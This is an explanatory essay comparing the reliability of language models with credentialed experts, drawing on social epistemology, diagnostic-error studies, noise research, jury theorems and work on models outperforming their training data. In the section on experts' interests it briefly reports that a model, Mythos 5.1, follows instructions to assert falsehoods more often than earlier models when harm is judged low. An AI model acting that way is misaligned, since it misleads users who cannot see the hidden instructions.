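# Do large language models deserve more trust than individual credentialed experts?

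## What is being compared, and what does it mean to trust one source more?

A large language model is a computer system that a company trains on a very large collection of writing to predict text, and then trains further to answer questions. Many people now ask these models the medical, legal and financial questions they used to take to a credentialed expert, someone certified as competent in a field by a university, licensing board or professional body. Which deserves more trust is partly an empirical question, since researchers can give both the same questions and count the correct answers. It is also a question in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people rationally depend on others for what they believe.

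In an everyday version of the case for trusting the model, miki123211, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, argued that a model's medical advice is right x% of the time and a doctor's is right y% of the time. The commenter added that x has risen from zero within a few years while y has mostly stayed the same, so x might one day exceed y. The underlying rule, to trust the source with the higher number, is hard to dispute, but neither x nor y is a single number.

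How much trust a language model deserves depends on which model it is. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a study of chatbots' medical answers that had tested the versions available in February 2025, fourteen months earlier. Even one model can give different answers under different names. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some biology questions, and Mythos relaxes them for vetted users. How much trust an expert deserves also depends on which expert it is, since a cardiologist looking at a rash may do little better than a well-read patient.

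Both numbers also depend on the questions. The doctor Helen Salisbury points out in BMJ Future Health (2026) that constructed cases and exam questions usually have a right answer, whereas much of the work with real patients is judging how serious and urgent the problem is. Who is asking matters too. One reply to miki123211 held that reliable access to a 70% expert is better than no access to a 99% one, which is true but relevant only to someone who cannot get an appointment.

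### How a model is made

Large language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable, and repeats this across the whole collection of training text. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, whether or not the continuation is true. In post-training, developers shape the model's answers using examples of good replies, people's ratings of competing replies, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

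A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, which for Claude Fable 5.1 is June 2026. Many products also let the model look things up when someone asks a question. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 5, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, direct the model to check for newer information about a recent event when it can search. An answer may therefore rest on training, on a page the model has just found, or on both.

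Models of 2026 are trained on more than web pages. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It also lists images, audio and video, non-public material from partners, users' conversations, and text generated by earlier OpenAI models. Experienced professionals were hired to help create further data representing real work in their fields, so part of the model's ability in a profession comes from members of that profession. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also lists physical texts that the company acquired.

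A person who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for fifty years would get through about 2 billion words. At three quarters of a word per token, 10 trillion tokens is more than three thousand times that, so we can safely say that a model has read more than any doctor. It is much harder to find out exactly what it has read. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, all providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. Researchers on the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project have found 80 such summaries and graded most of them. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's got a C and a D+. A patient cannot learn from either summary whether the model's view of a disease came from the current treatment guideline or from a few hundred forum threads.

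### What a credential certifies

According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman in *Experts* (2001), established authorities certify a trainee when she shows that she has mastered the methods, and knows or believes the propositions, that they consider fundamental. A medical licence thus records agreement with the certifiers. It does not include the doctor's rate of correct diagnoses, and, as Thomas Grundmann points out in a chapter also called *Experts*, it mostly reflects past competence.

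A credential is still worth something if the certifiers have shown that they get things right, because then, Goldman argues, the people they train plausibly have comparable knowledge and methods. If the certifiers have not shown this, the credential is weak evidence of expertise. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, whose critique of the mental health professions cast serious doubt on their expertise despite their credentials.

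An expert, for Goldman, has an extensive stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply it to new questions. Grundmann asks for more, and his reason bears on the argument from reading. He imagines Max, who cannot do any advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend and passes on the friend's answers. Max's answers are almost always true, and Max is no mathematician. Being told a great many truths does not make anyone an expert, so the sheer size of a model's training data settles nothing until someone tests it on questions whose answers it could not simply repeat. (For the person who only wants an answer, Max will do perfectly well, as long as the friend picks up the phone.)

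### Reliability, calibration, trust and authority

Reliability is the share of a source's answers to a given kind of question that are correct. To measure it, researchers score every source against the same reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. If a dermatologist's diagnoses from photographs of moles match the later biopsies in 85 out of 100 cases, the dermatologist is 85% reliable on moles like those, but may be more or less reliable on rashes.

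The figure also depends on what happens when a source declines to answer. Suppose one source answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 54 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 75 right. The first is right 90% of the time when it answers, against 75% for the second, but the second gives 21 more correct answers and 19 more wrong ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on factual questions it had to answer without looking anything up, the model abstained less often than its predecessor and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

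Calibration is the match between how confident a source is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. If two doctors are both right 80% of the time, the one who admits when she is guessing is more useful, because her patients know when to get a second opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes researchers who concluded that clinicians "preserve uncertainty" as they work through the possible diagnoses, while models settle too early on a single answer. Settling too early would be a fault even in a model that was usually right.

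Most philosophers distinguish trust from reliance, which is acting on a source because it usually works. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry is an alarm clock. Its owner relies on it and may be disappointed if it breaks, but it has not betrayed her. Trusting someone in the stricter sense also means expecting them to honour a commitment. A patient who trusts his surgeon in this sense expects her to tell him if she makes a mistake, and if she hides it, he has a grievance however often her operations succeed.

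Proper measurements of x and y could settle the question if trusting a model more just means relying on it more, but not if trust is meant in the stricter sense, even if x were 100. Philosophers disagree over what trust adds to reliance, and some hold that it adds only a judgement that the risk is low.

An epistemic authority is a source much better placed than you to get the truth on some subject, and able to help you get it. Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022) gives the example of a virologist talking to a layperson about a pandemic. In his account, whether a source is an authority depends on the person, the subject, the time and the goal. Parents are authorities on elementary algebra for their small children without being experts in it, and a doctor stops being an authority for her patient if she starts prescribing 4,000 pills a day. The gap must also be substantial, so a source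 that is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

On this view, a doctor who scores 78% has little reason to treat a model that scores 80% as her authority, but her patient, who would score far below both, might defer to either, meaning he might adopt an answer because the source gave it. Philosophers disagree about whether software can be an authority at all. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, and Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the possibility, while *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues against it.

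### The novice and the rival experts

A patient whose doctor disagrees with a language model usually doesn't know enough to check either answer. Goldman studied this problem with two human experts, as when a juror hears opposing expert witnesses. The novice has no opinions on the subject that he is confident enough to use, he cannot become an expert in the time available, and the two answers cannot both be true. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still justify the novice in believing one side more than the other, and none of them requires both sides to be human.

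Goldman begins with the arguments each side offers. A novice can seldom judge these directly, because only someone in the field could verify most of the premises. But the novice can watch the exchange, and if one expert rebuts every objection while the other never does, Goldman takes that as some sign of superior knowledge. He warns that speed and polish are poor guides, because well-coached witnesses have both. Grundmann gives this indicator no substantial weight, because a quack might do just as well. A doctor has to defend her view within the length of an appointment, while a model can produce a fluent reply to any objection in seconds, as readily for a wrong answer as for a right one, so Grundmann's doubt applies more strongly to the model.

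Trust can also rest on agreement from other experts. A patient can get a second opinion on a doctor's verdict, and a user could similarly check a model's answer with another model. But OpenAI and Anthropic both list Common Crawl among their sources of training data, and Goldman argues that a second source's agreement adds nothing if it would have been just as likely to agree had the first been wrong.

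Third-party appraisals, including credentials, seem at first glance to favour the doctor, because she has a licence, perhaps a specialist qualification, and colleagues who know her work. A model has test scores, some of them produced by outsiders, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself.

A novice can often discover a source's interests and biases more easily than its competence. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A surgeon may earn more by operating than by waiting. A model has no income at stake, but the companies that build it and put it into products have interests, and they can write standing instructions that the user never sees. Anthropic reports that, when the likely harm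 is low, Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert falsehoods more often than the company's recent models do.

Goldman puts most hope in experts' track records. He argues that a novice who cannot judge an expert's answer when it is given can sometimes check it later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. Anyone can also see that an air conditioner works again, or that a patient has recovered faster than untreated patients do. Grundmann thinks the method is useful only in some fields, because many make few predictions that a layperson can check.

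The model's best claim to trust is that its track record can be measured. Researchers can give it thousands of questions with known answers and publish the score, whereas a patient can rarely find out how often his doctor has been right and sees too few of her cases to estimate it. But each score applies to only one version. The AI Accountability Lab lists seven versions of Claude Opus alone, from 4.1 to 5.5, and one version's score is only indirect evidence of how accurate the next will be.

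### One expert, a panel and a profession

"Better than the experts" can mean better than an individual expert, a panel, or expert consensus. An individual expert has gaps in her knowledge and has bad days. A panel is several experts who judge the same case and combine their answers by vote or discussion, as when a hospital's cancer specialists meet to discuss one patient's scans. Expert consensus is what most qualified people in a field accept after criticism and debate. Jäger counts teams and scientific communities, as well as individuals, as possible epistemic authorities.

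Panels and professions answer different questions. Medicine has a consensus on whether a certain drug lowers blood pressure, but not on whether a particular patient's cough is pneumonia, which somebody has to judge case by case. A credentialed expert may also reject the consensus. Grundmann, who thinks agreement among scientists is the best sign of truth that laypeople have, gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. Someone who believed a model over Duesberg on that point would be siding with the profession against one of its members.

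Researchers often use an expert panel to write the reference standard. A model scored against that standard can outperform individual doctors but not the panel, because any answer that differs from the panel's counts as an error, even when the panel is wrong.

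## How reliable is a single credentialed expert?

Medicine has some of the most detailed records of expert error, because a later scan, biopsy or autopsy often reveals what the first doctor missed. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery et al., 2023) estimates that 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled after clinicians miss or delay the diagnosis of a dangerous disease.

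The researchers estimated this number from 15 diseases that do great harm when a doctor misses them, such as stroke, sepsis and lung cancer. For each disease, they multiplied the number of new US cases a year by the share that clinicians miss at first, and then by the share of misses that end in death or permanent disability. Clinicians miss 17.5% of the roughly 952,000 strokes a year, or 166,000. A little over half of those misses end in serious harm. Adding the remaining vascular diseases, infections and cancers brought the total to 603,000. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of serious harm from misdiagnosis to those three groups, so the researchers divided by 0.758 to include all other diseases. The result was about 795,000, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000.

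The weakest part of the estimate is the share of misses that end in serious harm. In an editorial in the same journal, *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) point out that this share rests on five studies with a total of 374 deaths and disabilities. Two of the five asked doctors to recall a diagnostic error, and doctors probably recall the worst ones best. They also object to counting diseases that the hospital listed only as a secondary diagnosis, since a missed disease that killed someone would normally be listed first. Leaving those out lowers the estimate to 549,000, which they consider closer to the truth. They would also prefer to say that errors "contributed to" these harms, because some of the patients would have died even with a prompt diagnosis. Newman-Toker also led a related report on emergency departments. According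 to *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report*, ten professional organisations of emergency doctors published a letter disputing its data and conclusions.

The miss rate matters more than the total for a comparison with a model. The average miss rate across the dangerous diseases was 11.1%, but clinicians missed just 1.5% of heart attacks and as many as 62.1% of spinal abscesses. These figures cover only people who had the disease, so they leave out false alarms and the great majority of visits, in which nothing dangerous is wrong. Newman-Toker and colleagues put the chance of serious harm from misdiagnosis at under 0.1% per visit.

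The 11.1% figure measures what happens to patients in a health system, so it is only a rough guide to how good any individual in that system is. A patient with a stroke may depend on a triage nurse, an emergency doctor and a radiologist, and some diagnoses go wrong because a test result never reaches the person who ordered it.

### Estimating probabilities

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues gave written scenarios to 553 primary care clinicians, about nine in ten of them doctors. Each clinician estimated how likely a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians then used published evidence to set the reference answers.

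One scenario described a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and no particular risk factors for breast cancer. Based on the evidence, her chance of having it was 0.2% to 0.3%, rising to between 3% and 9% after a positive mammogram. The clinicians' median estimates were 5% before the test and 50% after a positive result. After a negative result, their median estimate was still 5%, when the correct figure was below 0.05%. Clinicians overestimated the chance of disease in the other scenarios too. For a smoker with fever and a productive cough, their median estimate of the chance of pneumonia before an X-ray was 80%, compared with 25% to 42% based on the evidence.

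The survey also included a question that needed no medical knowledge. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it catches every case but also gives a positive result in 5% of healthy people. How likely is someone with a positive result to have the disease? Out of 1,000 people, the one with the disease tests positive, as do about 50 of the 999 who are healthy, so the correct answer is 1 in 51, or about 2%. The median response was 95%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* describes the same tendency to overestimate among 414 family physicians in Istanbul.

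Some of the clinicians were evidently not used to putting a number on a diagnosis, and a doctor can treat patients well without doing so. But the clinicians also said what they would do next. In a scenario about a man with foul-smelling urine and no pain, 71% would prescribe antibiotics after a positive urine culture, although his chance of a urinary infection was at most 8.3%, according to the evidence. The researchers quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer concluded that clinicians keep several diagnoses open. Clinicians may well do so and still attach badly calibrated probabilities to those diagnoses.

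### Bias and noise

Most of the clinicians in that survey erred in the same direction, which is a bias. Experts can also err in different directions, and Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this scatter "noise" in their book *Noise*.

Kahneman and his two coauthors take their main example from an insurance company. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes giving the same case to some 50 people and asking each to put a dollar value on it. He then took pairs of underwriters, the employees who set premiums, and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. When he and his coauthors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected between experts, the median answer was 10%. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* reports a median difference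 of 55% between the underwriters and 43% between the claims adjusters, who decide payouts.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* illustrates a 55% difference with two quotes, one of $9,500 and one of $16,700. Such errors don't balance out, because the low quote may win business that loses money and the high one may send the customer to a competitor.

Statisticians combine the two kinds of error in one equation:

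mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose the right premium is $13,000. If every underwriter in one office quotes $15,000, the bias is $2,000 and there is no noise. If half the underwriters in a second office quote $9,500 and half quote $16,700, the average quote is off by only $100, but the noise is $3,600 and the typical error is about the same. The second office serves its customers worse even though it has almost no bias.

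Noise can be measured even in fields where nobody can look up the right answer. If two people quote $9,500 and $16,700 for the same policy, they must be wrong by at least $3,600 on average, whatever the right premium is. A customer who gets only one quote can't see this disagreement, and neither can a defendant sentenced by one judge. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* cites a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years.

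### Clinicians against formulas

A formula has no noise, because the same inputs always produce the same answer. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, at predicting outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

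William Grove and colleagues gathered 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas were clearly better in 63, clinicians were better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65. Clinicians therefore at least matched the formulas in more than half of the studies, though people often cite this meta-analysis as a decisive win for formulas. Still, matching a formula that costs nothing to run is not much of a defence of a professional with years of training.

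The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed how much of the gap comes from inconsistency. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he then fitted a formula that predicted that clinician's own judgements from the 11 scores on the test. On new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was copied from. It had no knowledge that the clinician lacked, but it applied the clinician's own weighting of the scores every time, with no lapses. (The formula never had a bad night's sleep.)

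Kahneman and Klein warn against reading these results as proof that experts are inept. The studies mostly concern outcomes that are hard for anyone to predict, and the formulas were often wrong too. None of the studies found clinicians overlooking a strong cue that the formula used. Where simple and dependable cues exist, people with enough practice usually find them. Formulas do better than people when the cues are weak, because they pick up faint patterns and apply them consistently.

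### Political forecasts

Political outcomes are among the hardest to predict. Over almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from about 280 people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, each question offered three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between, and the expert rated how likely each was.

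Dan Gardner and Tetlock summarise the results in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. The experts outperformed a group of undergraduates, but Kahneman and Klein report that the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts.

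Collins partly defends the experts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, noting that they were filling in a survey with nothing at stake, probably often without much thought. He adds that this makes it odd that they did so badly in their own fields, where they might already have had a worked-out model. Specialist knowledge helps on some questions. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes in national borders.

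### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein, Kahneman's co-author on the 2009 article, had spent his career studying highly skilled experts. He found that fire commanders usually consider a single plan, imagine how it would play out, and act on it if it seems to work. Klein and Kahneman expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. They saw an expert's quick judgement as recognition, in which something in the situation resembles a pattern in memory and the memory supplies the answer.

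An expert's judgment can be reliable only if the environment is regular, meaning that what the expert can observe has a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert also needs a chance to learn those relationships through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

A chess master can learn reliable patterns because everything relevant is on the board and a bad move usually gets punished within the hour. After roughly 10,000 hours of practice, a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. A stock picker also gets plenty of practice, with prices that change every second. But if public information reliably showed that a share was going to rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. That leaves almost nothing stable to learn, so the stock picker's feedback mostly reflects luck, even though a lucky run feels just like skill.

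| Expert and task | Are there dependable cues? | Is feedback prompt and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess master choosing a move | Yes | Yes |
| Fire commander at an ordinary building fire | Yes | Yes |
| Weather forecaster predicting tomorrow's rain | Yes, though never certain ones | Yes, the next day |
| Psychotherapist predicting a patient's long-term progress | Weak ones | No, it is late and ambiguous |
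| Stock picker choosing shares | Almost none | Prompt, but mostly luck |
| Political analyst forecasting ten years ahead | Almost none | No |

An earlier review by the psychologist James Shanteau fits this pattern. He found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Doctors, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and bad at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think expertise is usually uneven in this way.

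Limited experience and feedback may help explain why doctors miss some conditions more often than others. The United States has about 1.2 million heart attacks a year but only about 14,000 spinal abscesses, so a doctor may go years without seeing an abscess. When an emergency doctor misses a diagnosis and sends the patient home, the patient may later go to a different hospital, and the first doctor then learns nothing from the mistake. Differences in the available tests probably also affect miss rates.

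Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease himself and made his predictions come true.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can't tell whether their own judgement came from experience or from a misleading shortcut. They recommend looking instead at how regular the environment is and how much opportunity the expert has had to learn it.

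### What the tests leave out

Written cases and test scores contain only what somebody thought to write down, so they are an unfair basis for judging a practitioner whose skill lies partly in noticing things. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how. When researchers questioned them closely about particular babies, the nurses identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature and so could not have been used by any formula or model that relied on it.

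Doctors do much better against formulas when they see the patient in person. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that tested doctors against diagnostic scoring rules on real patients. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, doctors and rules missed a similar share of cases. The rule missed more in 8 and fewer in 2, and in those 2 it also raised more false alarms. In a study of 7,940 emergency patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, clinicians caught 69% of the clots and a standard scoring rule caught 68%.

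Many of the studies had flaws, but a common one probably favoured the rules, because researchers may have known the diagnosis when they applied them. The rules also often relied on information that the examining doctor had collected, so even a tie gives the doctor too little credit. Most differences between the rules and the clinicians reflected how cautious each was. In another large study of lung clots, a stricter rule caught 96% of clots and the clinicians caught 71%, but the rule classed only 24% of patients as low-risk, compared with the clinicians' 67%. Whether the rule is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed clot is compared with thousands of unnecessary scans.

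Averages also hide the best performers. Tetlock's experts fell into two overlapping groups, which he called hedgehogs and foxes. The hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything, often called outcomes certain or impossible, and did worse than random guessing. The foxes drew on many sources, changed direction often and said "maybe" a lot. They beat random guessing and sometimes beat the rule of always predicting more of the same, though not by much.

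A person who could choose a fox, Tetlock's term for an expert who draws on many ideas, would do better than his averages suggest. But choosing one is difficult because hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, sound more like experts. Similarly, a patient who can't tell good doctors from mediocre ones should expect roughly average performance, however good the best doctors are.

### Does a better credential mean better judgement?

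Tetlock's foxes and hedgehogs did not differ in qualifications, and years of experience made no difference to forecasters' accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock write that the advantage doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes give a forecaster over an attentive reader of good newspapers is "disconcertingly close to zero".

In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, training made little difference to clinicians' estimates of probability, although they work in a more regular environment, where it might be expected to count for more. After the positive mammogram, the median estimate was 60% among doctors still in specialist training, 50% among fully trained doctors, and 60% among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All three were far above 9%, the highest estimate the evidence supported.

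We can learn little from these comparisons about the value of a licence, because everyone in the survey was a trained clinician or a doctor in training. A licence might distinguish its holders very well from the general public without showing which of them are better than others. More specific evidence, such as exam scores or a surgeon's own results, might show that better, and so might the opinion of colleagues. Klein's fire companies identified their best commanders that way, by saying that a fire would not have spread so far if a certain person had been in charge.

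Even a credential that perfectly predicted an expert's average skill would be a poor guide to their skill at a particular task, because it covers a whole field and skill varies within it. A medical licence, for example, covers both heart attacks, which doctors rarely miss, and spinal abscesses, which they miss more often than not.

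## How can a model trained to imitate people outperform each of them?

Pretraining teaches a model to write what people would have written, but the model can still be more accurate than each of those people, because they often make different mistakes and combining their answers can remove many of them. The mathematics behind this dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, proved a theorem about groups that choose between two answers by majority vote.

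The theorem has two premises, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). The first is that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that it is above one half. The second is that the voters are independent, so learning that one of them is right doesn't make it more likely that another is. If both premises hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (by two voters at a time, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 100%.

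| Number of voters | Chance of a correct majority if each voter is right 60% of the time | The same if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding two voters to a group of eleven shows why a larger group does better. The new voters can change the result only if it was decided by one vote, so we can treat ten of the original voters as evenly split and the eleventh as deciding. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the eleventh has a 40% chance of being wrong and the new voters have a 36% chance of both being right, so they correct a wrong verdict in 14.4% of these close cases. They overturn a correct verdict in 60% × 16%, or 9.6%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the two figures are reversed and each new pair does more harm than good.

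Real voters seldom satisfy the independence premise, since even people who never speak to each other may have seen the same misleading evidence, and shared mistakes don't cancel out. The competence premise can also fail. Jurors might be right about most trials and still be wrong more often than not when a witness lies convincingly, and in those trials a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible but defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

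### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

A diagnosis has many possible answers, so doctors can't simply vote yes or no. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used a points system instead. On an online platform, 2,069 doctors and medical students had worked independently through 1,572 teaching cases, listing possible diagnoses in order. The researchers gave each person's first diagnosis one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point, then added up each group's points. They counted an individual or a group as correct if the top three diagnoses included one the case's author intended.

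Individuals were right 62.5% of the time and groups of nine 85.6%. Pairs did 12.5 percentage points better than individuals, so adding one person produced more than half of that gain. Pooling also made up for a lack of specialist training. On 166 cases in their own fields, specialists were right 66.3% of the time, compared with 77.7% for pairs of people from other fields and 85.5% for groups of nine.

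Some of the advantage may come from the scoring. A doctor who named only one diagnosis had one chance to be right, while a pooled list was more likely to fill all three places. But groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points when the researchers counted only one diagnosis from each person and each group. A bigger limitation is that Barnett and colleagues compared the groups with the average participant, so the best diagnosticians may have been as good as the groups or better. Almost 80% of the participants were students or doctors in training, although the fully trained doctors scored no higher than the residents and fellows. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, found a benefit for general practitioners too, using simulated groups.

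Somebody only had to collect these doctors' answers and add them up, without the doctors meeting or discussing anything. Training a model does something similar with what people have written.

### What transcendence means

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave a name and a definition to the case in which a model outperforms everyone it imitates. They call the people whose output makes up the training data "experts", even if those people are beginners. If there are k of them, and R stands for an average score on some set of test questions, a model achieves transcendence when

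R(model) > max{R(expert 1), R(expert 2), …, R(expert k)}

In words, the model's average score is higher than the best expert's average score on the same questions.

The definition compares overall scores, so a model can transcend a specialist without being better at her specialty. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of law questions and 30% of cryptography questions right, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. A model that scored 78% in each subject would transcend both experts, but someone with a legal problem would still do better to ask the lawyer.

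*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform each of the people it imitates: denoising, selection and generalisation. Each depends on some kind of diversity in the training data.

### Denoising

Suppose 50% of the people who answered a question in writing gave answer A, 30% gave B and 20% gave C. A model that predicted their writing perfectly would assign the answers those probabilities. Its reply then depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the program picks at random according to the probabilities, so the model gives A half the time, like a randomly chosen writer. At lower temperatures, the program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A's share rises to 66% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 99% at 0.1. Close to zero, the model always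 gives A, which is the answer that would win a vote.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator can't outperform the best expert it imitates at temperature 1 if every expert is equally likely to have answered each question, because its score is the average of the experts' scores. At a low temperature, it can outperform them all. This is possible even with a single expert who usually gives the right answer but sometimes picks one at random, because a low temperature favours the expert's most frequent answer, which is still the right one. Goldberg's formulas similarly outperformed the clinicians whose judgements they copied, by leaving out the clinicians' lapses.

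The researchers tested the idea on chess by training small models on games from the website Lichess between players rated below a certain level. The models were given the moves and the result as text, without the rules or a view of the board. The researchers measured each model's rating in 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500.

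Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but in some positions the gain was more than 5. A weak player often plays sensibly for twenty moves and then gives away a queen. Weak players make these blunders at different moments, so in any one position the sensible move is usually the most common one.

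A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 isn't due to random mistakes. The 2000-rated player knows things the 1500-rated player hasn't learned, and voting among 1500-rated players can't supply that knowledge. In the positions common enough to compare, stronger players' moves also varied less, which left less noise to remove. Even the successful models played below master level, and the researchers expected the one trained on the weakest players to lose more games than it won against Stockfish's lowest level. They point out that denoising removes errors but gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

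A chess player's knowledge is hard to measure, so Abreu and colleagues built an invented world in which they could control exactly what each expert knew. It had about 25,000 people, places and other things with made-up names, connected by 54,500 facts such as where someone died or who governed a country. Each simulated expert had true beliefs about some of the facts and false beliefs about the rest, and wrote short paragraphs stating its beliefs. The researchers then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the paragraphs. Because the facts were fictional, they couldn't have appeared in GPT-2's earlier training data.

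With 100 simulated experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1 it did about as well as a single expert.

A large group whose members are each right 20% of the time would usually choose the wrong answer in Condorcet's two-answer vote. It can succeed here because the wrong votes can be split among many answers. If 20 out of 100 experts name the correct town and the other 80 split among 40 wrong towns, the correct town gets 20 votes and each wrong one gets about two. Wrong answers were scattered this way in the simulation because each expert's false beliefs were chosen at random. People who don't know where a fictional governor died would scatter like this, but people who wrongly believe that cold weather causes colds all give the same wrong answer.

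Votes are also harder to count in real writing, because people word the same answer differently. Suppose 30 people write "heart attack", 25 write "myocardial infarction" and 45 write "indigestion". The first two mean the same thing, so 55 people chose a heart attack, but the most common answer is "indigestion". Barnett and colleagues had people with medical training decide when two differently worded diagnoses matched, and the invented world had a fixed wording for each kind of fact. A model choosing one word at a time has neither, although the problem may be smaller for a model that has learned that the two phrases mean the same thing.

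### Selection

When most people are wrong about something in the same way, a model can still do well if the people who are right do most of the writing. A lawyer is more likely than a cryptographer to write about contracts, for example. Abreu and colleagues worked out what this requires for two experts, a and b. Write r(a,x) for a's expected score on question x, and g(a|x) for the probability that a piece of training text about x came from a. For the model to achieve transcendence, it must be true that

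E[(r(a,x) − r(b,x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where E is the average over the test questions. In words, whoever is better on a question must tend to be the one who writes more about it.

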